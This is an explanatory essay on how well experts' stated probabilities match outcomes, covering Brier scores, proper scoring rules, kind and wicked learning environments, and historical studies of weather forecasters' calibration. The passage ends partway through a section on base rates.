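# Kind and wicked learning environments: when outcome feedback produces calibrated experts

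## What does it mean for an expert to be well calibrated?

An expert is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often their claims turn out to be true. About 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance, for example, prove true. A patient who hears "90% chance of success" from a surgeon may decide differently from one who hears "60%", but the number helps only if operations given that chance succeed about that often. Meteorologists and psychologists have studied calibration for decades, and much of their work examines what kinds of practice and feedback teach people how far to trust their own judgment.

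Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together, not of a single one. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), gives the example of a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to a statement that proves false. That one result doesn't show that the judge is poorly calibrated, but it would be clear if the judge assigned 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 proved true. The usual fault is overconfidence, which means being right less often than one's stated probabilities imply. For example, someone whose 80% claims come true 70% of the time is overconfident, and would be underconfident if they came true 95% of the time.

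Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, whatever the numbers used. A doctor who says "99% likely" of every patient who has pneumonia and "98% likely" of every patient who does not discriminates perfectly. But if only one patient in ten has pneumonia, those probabilities are far too high on average. That one in ten is the base rate, the frequency of the event in the whole set of cases.

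### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a "reliability diagram", charts a person's record. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a researcher collects many stated probabilities on questions with checkable answers and sorts them into ranges such as 60 to 69%. For each range, the researcher plots the share of claims that proved true against the average probability stated. If the person is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

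Overconfidence looks different on the chart depending on the form of the question. Suppose the question is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In one format, the respondent picks an answer and states the probability, from 50% up, that it is right. An overconfident person's points then fall below the diagonal. In the other format, the respondent gives a probability from 0 to 100% for a given statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone" or "it will rain tomorrow". If the respondent is overconfident, statements given 5% turn out to be true more often than that and statements given 95% less often, so the line through the points is too flat, as Stone and Opel (2000) explain in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*.

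In this second format, a curve that lies entirely below the diagonal means that the forecaster gives the event too high a probability, which is a different fault from overconfidence. For example, a forecaster might say 30% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 90% on equally many days when it rains 80% of the time. Her confidence in the outcome she considers likelier is then 70% in the first group and 90% in the second, and she is right 80% of the time in both. Her average confidence and average success are both 80%, so a simple measure of overconfidence gives zero, even though neither forecast is calibrated.

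These curves can mislead when the sample is small. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) sorted rain forecasts from a single three-month season in Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and then 11 probability ranges, and the three curves looked drastically different. Their remedy includes a method for choosing the ranges from the data, and a band around the diagonal that shows how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance. If an expert's 80% claims do have an 80% chance of being right, usually between 34 and 45 out of 50 will come true. With only 10 claims, the usual range is 6 to 10, which is too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated expert from a fairly overconfident one.

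A good diagram also includes a small bar chart showing how often the forecaster used each probability, as in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000). Without it, a reader cannot tell a forecaster who often gives probabilities of 10% or 90% from one who nearly always stays close to the base rate. If two forecasters are equally well calibrated, the one whose probabilities are more widely spread is more accurate.

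### Three forecasters over 100 days

The standard single measure of a forecasting record is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his original figures are double the modern ones.

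Three forecasters predict the chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on half of them. Forecaster A says 20% on 50 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 80% on the other 50, of which 40 are rainy. On the 20% days, each rainy day adds a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 and each dry day adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 6.4 + 1.6 = 8. The 80% days also add 8, by symmetry. Dividing the total of 16 by 100 days gives a Brier score of 0.16. Forecaster B sorts the days into the same two groups but says 5% and 95%. Forecaster C says 50% every day.

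The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

= Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

Here qₖ is one of the probabilities the forecaster uses, nₖ is the number of days out of N on which the forecaster uses it, fₖ is the share of those days with rain, and b is the base rate. Calibration error is thus the average squared gap between what the forecaster said and what then happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the rain frequency in each group and the overall frequency, so it grows as the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the weather. (Much of the literature calls calibration error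 "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".)

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Share of those days with rain | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 5% / 95% | 20% / 80% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B knows as much about the weather as A. But B is 95% sure of one outcome or the other every day and is right only 80% of the time, and this overconfidence accounts for the whole difference between their scores. Replacing every 5% with 20% and every 95% with 80% would correct it and make B's record the same as A's. Siegert shows that, in general, calibration error equals the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Such replacements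 would not help C. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot supply discrimination.

C is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Similarly, the doctor in Stone and Opel's example gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. This is right over the long run but doesn't help predict the sex of any particular child. Forecasters can therefore be well calibrated without any skill at telling cases apart, but they need to know the base rate. If C moved to a town where rain falls on 10 days in 100 and kept saying 50%, the calibration error would rise from zero to 0.16.

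Overconfident B also easily beats calibrated C, because in this example B's good sorting improves the score more than the overconfidence worsens it. But if it had rained on 20 of B's 5% days and on 30 of B's 95% days, B would have scored 0.3625, far worse than C. Raw Brier scores are also a poor way to compare forecasters who faced different sets of cases. In the dry town, someone with no forecasting skill who says 10% every day scores 0.09, better than A's 0.16. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against such comparisons because some situations are easier to predict than others. Their warning also applies to ranking professions by their scores.

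### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier had a practical worry. Under many of the older scoring systems a forecaster could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by reporting what he thought. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: it is a scoring formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and announces q. Then

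Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest announcement minimizes the expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called "strictly proper". A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 95% raises the expected score to 0.2725, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

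Plausible alternatives to the squared penalty fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward false certainty. Dimitriadis and colleagues class a count of right and wrong calls as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls. Forecasters lose nothing by being honest under such a count, but they could also turn 60% into 99% without hurting their score.

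A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it does not make the belief correct. B may sincerely believe that rain is 95% likely on days when the true figure is 80%. B then expects a forecast of 95% to score best, so to improve, B has to find out that the belief is wrong.

### Outcome feedback and calibration feedback

B could find out in two ways. Outcome feedback means learning what happened in a case, as when B gives a 5% chance of rain and learns by evening whether it rained. Calibration feedback is a summary of how B's stated probabilities have compared with outcomes over many cases, such as "when you said 95%, it rained 80% of the time."

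Outcome feedback contains all the information B needs to detect overconfidence, but in a form that is hard to use. Over the 100 days, the outcome B thought likelier fails to occur 20 times, while B's probabilities imply only 5 such failures. No single evening shows that B is overconfident, because it should sometimes rain after a 5% forecast. The evidence is only in the total, which B will notice only by keeping a record or having an unusually good memory for failures. Calibration feedback provides that total, but someone has to write down the probabilities first. An expert who says "probably" or just acts leaves nothing to compare with the outcomes, however promptly they arrive.

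Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, separate calibration feedback from scoring-rule feedback, in which the forecaster receives only an overall score. An overall score is a poor guide to what needs fixing. B scores 0.1825, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 24% and 76% but sorts the days a little less well scores 0.1824. B should give less extreme probabilities, while the other forecaster should learn more about weather. Calibration and scoring-rule feedback are both types of performance feedback, which is information about the accuracy of one's judgments. Stone and Opel contrast this with environmental feedback, which is information about the subject matter, such as telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. One would expect environmental feedback to improve discrimination, but there is no obvious reason why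 it should cure overconfidence.

### The puzzle

Some experts learn to state probabilities that match how often they turn out right, while others stay overconfident after decades of practice. Weather forecasters and tournament bridge players are the standard examples of good calibration, and clinicians and stock pickers of poor calibration. The usual explanation is that forecasters and bridge players see frequent, prompt and unambiguous outcomes, while clinicians and stock pickers mostly do not. B's case suggests this explanation may be incomplete, because a person can see every outcome promptly and still not notice a gap between 95% and 80%. The professions may also differ in whether their members state numbers, whether anyone scores those numbers, and how hard the cases are. Prompt outcomes could be the main cause of good calibration, or they could merely be common in places where people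 also track how often they are right.

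## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked?

A learning environment is kind if the outcomes people see there accurately represent the cases they will judge later. It is wicked if those outcomes are missing, late, distorted or unrepresentative. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the two terms in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to help answer the older question of why people can do a job for decades without getting better at the judgments it requires.

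In a 1980 review of experiments on learning, *In One Word: Not from Experience*, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer had already put much of the blame on the learner. He argued that outcomes don't show what caused them. A doctor who watches patients recover or die still has to guess which symptoms mattered and then test the guess, and people do this badly when the connection is only probabilistic. They look for cases that fit the guess, and they expect a correct rule to work every time. Suppose a symptom points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time. The chance that it does so for ten patients in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a doctor who drops any rule after its first failure has about an 89% chance of dropping this useful one within ten patients.

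People may be better at learning from observations than Brehmer thought, at least when someone else collects the data. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, gave participants a limited set of observations and found that on average they were highly effective at picking out the statistical regularities. But participants with identical data disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome, and some ignored relevant variables or used irrelevant ones. Practitioners have a harder job, because they must also notice and remember the observations. Larrick and Feiler (2015), citing Brehmer, write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learning unaided may attend to the wrong cues and misremember what happened.

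Hogarth shifted attention from the learner to the environment. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) explains that people pick up many of their intuitions without effort or awareness, so they rarely ask whether what they happened to see was a fair sample. Their intuitions will be sound if the feedback is accurate and timely, but if it is lacking or misleading, they can become confident in quite inaccurate responses. Their own actions may mislead them. For example, you smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that they like you. If you hadn't smiled first, you might have concluded the opposite.

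### The physician who spread typhoid

Hogarth's most famous example comes from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A doctor in the early 20th century often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands. The patients he suspected did come down with typhoid, because he was infecting them.

This doctor had plenty of feedback, since he made many predictions and could see whether each patient fell ill. If he had written down "90%" for every patient he suspected, and 90% of them had developed typhoid, he would have counted as well calibrated. His record would have been accurate about patients he had touched, but he could not have learned from it who would have fallen ill anyway, which is what he believed he could detect. He could have found out by writing down his suspicions and not touching half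 of the patients.

### Where people learn and where they use what they learned

The doctor's mistake is easier to describe with the scheme that Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) set out in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. People acquire information in one setting and apply it in another, where they make a prediction or a choice. The learning environment is kind when the information in the two settings closely matches, and wicked when it doesn't. Whether an environment is kind or wicked therefore depends on what the person will later use the experience for.

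The information people learn from and the information relevant to their later predictions can be identical, one can contain the other, they can partly overlap, or they can have nothing in common. Daily rain forecasting for a single town comes close to a perfect match because the forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, the definition of rain stays the same, and tomorrow's forecast is the same kind of task as today's.

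In hiring, by contrast, the learning setting contains only part of what the manager needs. Managers have to judge all the applicants, but they see only how the people they hired perform. If a company hires only graduates of famous universities and most of them do well, the manager still doesn't know whether the rejected applicants would have done just as well. This is selective feedback, since the manager's own decision determines which outcomes the manager sees.

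Experience can also mislead when it includes cases that don't apply to the task. Suppose it rains on 30% of days over the year but only 10% of days in July, and a forecaster who has worked year-round for years takes a job that covers only July. Her experience includes the July days she needs, but if she relies on her general sense of how often it rains, she will overestimate the chance of rain.

Partial overlap is probably the most common case. An experienced fire commander who arrives at a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding knows a lot that still applies, such as how flames spread. Other knowledge, such as the signs that a house is about to collapse, may not apply, and the main difficulty is knowing which lessons do. The building may also have dangers the commander has never met.

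Sometimes feedback on one question doesn't help people answer another. A financial analyst may get good feedback on which companies will sell more of their products, but this helps little in judging which shares are too cheap, because the share price already reflects what other analysts know about sales. The typhoid doctor had the same problem. He wanted to know which patients would fall ill if he didn't touch them, and he could not learn this from the patients he had touched.

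Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that many errors occur because people implicitly assume the two settings match. A mismatch does less damage once somebody notices it. The July forecaster, for example, can look up the July figures. The 2015 paper's claim that kind environments are "a necessary condition for accurate inferences" therefore seems too strong, at least if it refers to one person's own experience. Larrick and Feiler also point out that people learn from each other's experience. People can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them, and medical students start from thousands of past studies rather than from their own patients.

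Why someone gathers experience may also matter. *Action-Based Learning* (2012) describes three experiments on how the decision people are making while they learn affects what they learn and how far it transfers to related decisions. Compared with traditional teaching, learning by deciding could be accurate and efficient, or it could be error-prone and biased. Two people who saw the same outcomes might therefore learn different things if they had different goals.

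### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Even good feedback is of little use when the environment has no stable patterns to learn. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled experts such as fire commanders, spent several years working out when they both trusted expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. First, the environment must provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

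Nurses in intensive care units for newborns appear to meet both conditions. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified the cues they used, some not yet in the medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an adult ward would have been a wicked environment for learning to detect infection in newborns.

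At the other extreme, Kahneman and Klein classify predictions of individual share prices and long-term political forecasts as very close to "zero-validity", where no available cue helps predict the outcome. Validity is a matter of degree and doesn't require certainty. Poker and bridge count as high-validity games because skill reliably improves a player's chances, even though a good player often loses a hand.

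Kahneman and Klein drew on an earlier comparison of professions by Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*. Decision researchers thought poorly of experts and cognitive psychologists thought highly of them, and Shanteau noticed that they had been studying different people. The first group mostly studied professionals who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and the second studied experts in fields such as physics. Shanteau's list of good performers includes livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. He then listed the features that distinguish the two sets of tasks:

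| Tasks where experts do well | Tasks where experts do poorly |
|---|---|
| Static things to judge | Changing things to judge |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behavior |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
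| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem cannot be broken into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Feedback is one of ten features here, and they tend to occur together. A grain inspector has almost all the features in the left column and a psychiatrist almost all those in the right, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference is due to feedback. Also, Shanteau compared competence in general, which is not the same as calibration.

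Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and poor at others. Auditors who are expert at checking accounts receivable, for instance, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is typical. Weather forecasters, too, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. It is therefore a mistake to call all of medicine or meteorology kind or wicked, since the same person can make judgments of both types within an hour.

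### How one case can inform the next

The psychologist Gideon Keren proposed a further condition in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), his study of how well bridge players judge their chances. The cases have to be related, so that players can learn something about the next case from the outcome of the last. Bridge hands differ, but they come from the same deck under the same rules, and similar problems recur. In a trivia quiz, by contrast, finding out that absinthe is a liqueur doesn't help anyone answer a question about the length of the Nile. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about political events, which often have unique conditions and no comparable cases to generalize from.

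It is hard to say what makes two cases similar enough. Robinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Context Matters in Expert Performance* that one established method for assessing experts lacks a theory of how to judge how similar problems are outside the laboratory, where context and content vary greatly.

Cases on different subjects can also be related because the same person judges them. One person answers all the trivia questions, so calibration feedback on her last 100 answers would help her judge how confident to be in the next one, whatever its topic. Keren's condition seems most important for people who see outcomes one at a time and don't track how often they are right.

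### Validity, feedback and calibration

Popular accounts usually simplify these ideas. Many general readers learned the terms from David Epstein's book *Range*, as did the engineer Brooker (*Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, 2019). *Kind and Wicked* (Walton, 2024) defines kind environments as those "where the rules are clear and feedback is immediate and accurate", and counts computer science as kind, partly because compilers highlight errors immediately. But daily rain forecasting is one of the standard examples of a kind environment, even though the weather has no clear set of rules. A compiler's error messages give excellent feedback on whether the programmer has followed the rules of the language, but not on whether the finished program does what its users need.

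Validity, feedback quality, and calibration are better treated separately. Validity is how well the available cues predict the outcome. Feedback quality depends on what the person gets to see of the outcomes. Calibration is how closely the person's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

Coin flips have perfect feedback but zero validity. Each result is immediate, unambiguous and representative of later flips, but nobody can learn to predict the next one. Retail demand can be predictable but give incomplete feedback. A store manager with unsold stock knows exactly how much customers wanted, but one who sells out learns only that they wanted more. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position come to underestimate average demand, even when they are trained in supply chains and paid to be accurate.

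A person can be calibrated even where validity is zero by stating the base rate every time, as forecaster C did in the rain example. A stock picker asked for the probability that a share will beat the median share next year can do this by always saying 50%.

The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. If a person's forecasts have no connection with the outcomes, then

Expected Brier score = b(1 − b) + (average forecast − b)² + variance of the forecasts

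where b is the base rate. The first term is outcome uncertainty, which no one can reduce. The second is zero if the forecasts are right on average. The third is the penalty for treating cases differently when there is no basis for doing so. The stock picker who always says 50% expects a score of 0.25. Another who says 30% for half the shares and 70% for the other half, on the strength of worthless research, expects 0.29.

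Low validity explains why stock pickers can't discriminate, but it doesn't explain why they are overconfident, since they could fall back on the base rate. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, whether or not it is any good. Some people also succeed by luck and mistake it for skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate. This is one person's recollection of a feeling rather than a measurement of stated probabilities, but it suggests that people can receive accurate feedback without changing how sure they feel.

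High validity doesn't guarantee calibration either, since someone who uses valid cues well can still be overconfident, like forecaster B.

### Is the explanation circular?

An obvious objection is that researchers call an environment wicked because experts do badly in it, then use its wickedness to explain why they do badly. Parts of the literature are open to this objection. Shanteau started with lists of good and poor performers and then looked for what distinguished them. Kahneman and Klein rely partly on Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts. They write that this consistent failure "suggests that the problem is in the environment". That may be so, but the experts could also have missed cues that were there. Kahneman and Klein also argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilized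 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This shows that small accidents can change history, but not that every long-term forecast is hopeless.

The best reply is to measure the environment without looking at the expert. Larrick and Feiler describe the usual method, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Researchers collect past cases, record the available cues, and use a statistical model to see how well the cues predict the outcome. The correlation between the model's predictions and the actual outcomes is called Rₑ, and it measures the predictability of the task. A simplified version of the standard equation shows how it limits the expert:

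Expert's accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes. G measures how closely the expert's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and Rₛ measures how consistently the expert applies it. (The full equation has another term for patterns that a simple linear model doesn't capture.) If G is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.75 and Rₑ is 0.4, the expert's accuracy is 0.24. An expert with the same consistency who weights the cues badly, with a G of 0.4, would also reach 0.24 in a field where Rₑ is 0.8. The first expert is doing fairly well in a hard field and the second is doing badly in an easy one, so telling them apart requires measuring the environment separately.

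Rₑ reflects only the cues that researchers thought to record, so it can understate how predictable a task is. Before anyone interviewed the nurses, a model built from textbook signs of infection might have made their task look less predictable than it was. A low Rₑ is therefore weaker evidence that a task is unpredictable than a high Rₑ is that a task is predictable. For share prices, we also have a theoretical reason to expect low validity, independent of anyone's track record. If public information could predict a price rise, traders would already have bid the price up.

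It is easier to assess feedback in advance. An observer can check how many outcomes the expert learns, how long they take to arrive, and whether the definition of success stays the same. The observer can also check whether the expert's decision affects the outcome or determines who sees it, and whether later cases will resemble earlier ones. A visitor to the typhoid ward could have spotted the problem by watching the doctor's hands, without knowing how many of his predictions came true.

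Researchers can also change the task and predict the result beforehand. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* tested the hypothesis that experts would have the largest advantage over novices on moderately structured problems, and the smallest on problems with very much or very little structure. The controlled experiment varied how structured the task was. On a moderately ill-structured problem, the experts used fewer but more informative pieces of information than the novices, made more accurate judgments, and were more confident. An equivalent test for calibration would hold the cues fixed, vary only the feedback, and compare people's stated probabilities with the outcomes.

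The labels are therefore not circular when someone assigns them in this way, before looking at performance. But a label based only on validity and feedback may predict skill better than it predicts calibration. Club bridge players see the result of each hand as promptly and clearly as experts do, yet Keren found that only the experts were well calibrated.

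## Why did weather forecasters become well calibrated?

American forecasters were already giving well-calibrated probabilities of rain in the 1960s, before computers produced such probabilities for them. Their working conditions explain much of this. On each shift, they estimated the probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation would fall at the official raingauge during a given period, usually 12 hours. They learned the outcome from the gauge within two days at most. In two years, the Philadelphia office alone made about 7,300 of these forecasts.

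The office also scored forecasters' probabilities against rain gauge readings. Forecasters therefore had both prompt outcomes and scores, and it is hard to tell which of them improved their calibration.

### From "a chance of rain" to a number

According to Stallard's report on the Philadelphia trial, *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued numerical rain probabilities as early as 1920. Most offices used words instead. Stallard complained that some forecasters said "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. To avoid criticism, forecasters also often promised rain or no rain outright when they had no way of knowing. Neither kind of forecast can be used to draw a calibration curve.

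Forecasters were slow to start expressing their uncertainty in numbers. In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters in Salt Lake City tried attaching confidence factors to their forecasts. The Travelers Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and the government's offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in 1956 and 1957. The National Weather Service (then the Weather Bureau) began issuing them nationwide in 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*).

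Long experience doesn't seem to have been essential. Frederick Sanders collected many short-range probability forecasts from instructors and students in a teaching laboratory at MIT. Even inexperienced forecasters showed skill, except with events that occurred very rarely or nearly always.

### Two years in Philadelphia

From February 1963 to January 1965, the duty forecaster in Philadelphia gave probabilities of precipitation four times a day. The forecasters had charts and local rules of thumb, but they chose the final probability themselves. The table shows the number of forecasts at each probability and how often precipitation followed. The hours in the table are counted from the time of the weather map the forecaster was using.

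| Stated chance | 12–24 hours ahead | 24–36 hours ahead | 36–48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of 198 | 11% of 304 | 16% of 191 |
| 20% | 19% of 157 | 25% of 197 | 21% of 124 |
| 30% | 33% of 68 | 34% of 70 | 34% of 46 |
| 40% | 37% of 49 | 44% of 55 | 33% of 30 |
| 50% | 52% of 23 | 54% of 24 | 31% of 16 |
| 60% | 61% of 61 | 50% of 70 | 52% of 27 |
| 70% | 69% of 32 | 69% of 29 | 70% of 10 |
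| 80% | 80% of 35 | 84% of 19 | 2 of 2 |
| 90% | 83% of 41 | 80% of 15 | 0 of 1 |

For the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, the observed frequency of precipitation was within three percentage points of the forecast for every probability up to 80%. The forecasters were a little overconfident at the top of the scale, although 34 wet periods out of 41 is not far from the 37 expected at a true 90%. Many of the larger gaps in the last column could also be luck, because they are based on so few forecasts. The 10% forecasts are an exception. Precipitation followed 30 of them when about 19 would be expected, so forecasters looking two days ahead probably underestimated the chance of precipitation in these cases.

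Stallard also compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a constant forecast of 22.5%, the 20-year base rate. The forecasters' score was 41% lower for 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% lower for 24 to 36 hours, and only 5% lower for 36 to 48 hours, when they could barely tell wet periods from dry ones. Yet calibration error was never more than 4% of the constant forecast's score, even in the last period.

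The trial's most informative result was that the forecasters almost lost their ability to tell wet periods from dry ones as they looked further ahead, and lowered their confidence to match. They gave precipitation a chance of 60% or more in 13% of their forecasts for the nearest of the three periods, 9% for the next and 5% for the last.

The forecasters' caution was partly due to office policy, which discouraged forecasts of 0% and 100% beyond the first period. The published figures pool two years of forecasts, so readers can't tell from them whether the forecasters improved during the trial or were already well calibrated when it began.

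Stallard thought that forecasters looking beyond 36 hours could not distinguish probabilities to within 10 points at 40% and above. He recommended that they use 20-point steps in that range. The coarser scale would stop them from claiming precision they didn't have, though it would not improve their discrimination.

### The same forecasters on an unfamiliar question

Forecasters who were well calibrated on one question about rain were not necessarily well calibrated on a closely related one. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy found this in St. Louis, where 14 forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts between November 1972 and March 1973. Each set included the usual forecast, which was the average chance of precipitation at a single point in the metropolitan area. It also included the chance of precipitation somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 raingauges.

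The forecasters were very well calibrated on the usual question. Their average forecast was 22.9%, and precipitation fell 22.7% of the time at the average gauge. If anything, they were slightly underconfident, since their low probabilities tended to be a little too high and their high ones a little too low.

On the second question they gave an average of 24.0%, but at least one gauge recorded precipitation in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the sets, the forecaster gave the whole area a lower chance than one of the points inside it, although the area's chance logically can't be lower than any point's. In 689 others, the forecaster gave the area the same chance as the point most likely to get wet. That would be right only if precipitation anywhere in the area always reached that point too.

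Feedback could explain the difference. The forecasters had regularly given point forecasts in their jobs and had learned from the official gauge how each one turned out. They could not learn from it whether it had rained on the other side of the city. Even the researchers had to wait for the readings from the 20 gauges (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*).

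But the forecasters may also have misunderstood the questions, even though every response sheet included written definitions. When Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters in 1972, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred to define it as the chance of precipitation somewhere in the area. A forecaster who thought the two questions were the same would give the same answer to both.

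The definition of the event also matters when scoring forecasts. During the last five months of the Philadelphia trial, Stallard checked the same group of forecasts, which averaged 17%, in two ways. They were slightly too high for the airport, where measurable precipitation fell in 14% of the periods. But they were too low when he used a network of ten stations and counted precipitation that was heavier or lasted more than an hour, which raised the figure to 22%.

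### Temperature forecasts in Denver

The form of the forecast may also affect calibration. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) asked four forecasters in Denver how uncertain they were about the day's high or low temperature. The forecasters averaged 26 years of experience, but less than six years of working with probabilities.

Two forecasters gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the temperature, and a wider range with a 75% chance. They could make the ranges narrower in settled weather and wider in changeable weather. The temperature fell within the ranges about as often as the forecasters had predicted, and the ranges were much narrower than ones based on past temperatures alone.

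The other two forecasters kept the width of the range fixed at 5°F or 9°F and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average.

All four forecasters could find out the actual temperature within a day or so, so prompt and unambiguous outcomes were not enough to prevent overconfidence in the second pair. Choosing a probability for a fixed range may be harder than choosing a range for a fixed probability. But with only two people in each group, the second pair may just have been more prone to overconfidence.

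Murphy and Winkler (1977) later reviewed operational and experimental programs in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature. The Denver and St. Louis results suggest, more narrowly, that forecasters can do this for questions and formats that suit them, and that their reliability on a new question or format has to be checked before it is assumed.

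### What happened when Dutch forecasters saw their record

Murphy and Daan (1984), in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, tested feedback more directly in an experiment in the Dutch town of Zierikzee. They gave forecasters feedback on their first year of probability forecasts, then compared that year's forecasts with the second year's. The calibration feedback was effective, and another field study of forecasters in 1985 also found that it helped.

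The forecasters saw the weather they had predicted throughout the first year, so they presumably knew how most of their forecasts had turned out. If a summary still helped them, then a year of seeing outcomes had not corrected all their errors. We would expect this from the example of forecaster B, whose overconfidence showed up only in the total.

The experiment had no control group. By the second year the forecasters had received feedback, but they also had another year of practice, and the weather may have been easier to predict. The paper's title names both "feedback and experience" because the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Murphy and Daan could have separated them by giving the summary to only half of the forecasters and letting the rest continue with outcomes alone.

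Looking at calibration and discrimination separately helps a little in judging the effect of calibration feedback, which helps forecasters correct their probabilities but doesn't show them which days will be wet. More practice or easier weather could improve discrimination too, so a better overall score is weaker evidence for calibration feedback than better calibration is.

The benefit must also depend on how much calibration error there is to correct. In Philadelphia, the forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead had so little that removing all of it would have barely changed the Brier score.

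### Could base rates or computers explain it?

Base rates can't explain the Philadelphia table, in which precipitation followed the 80% forecasts about eight times as often as the 10% forecasts. Forecasters know how often it rains where they work, and they could be well calibrated by stating that base rate every time, as forecaster C does, but then all their forecasts would be the same.

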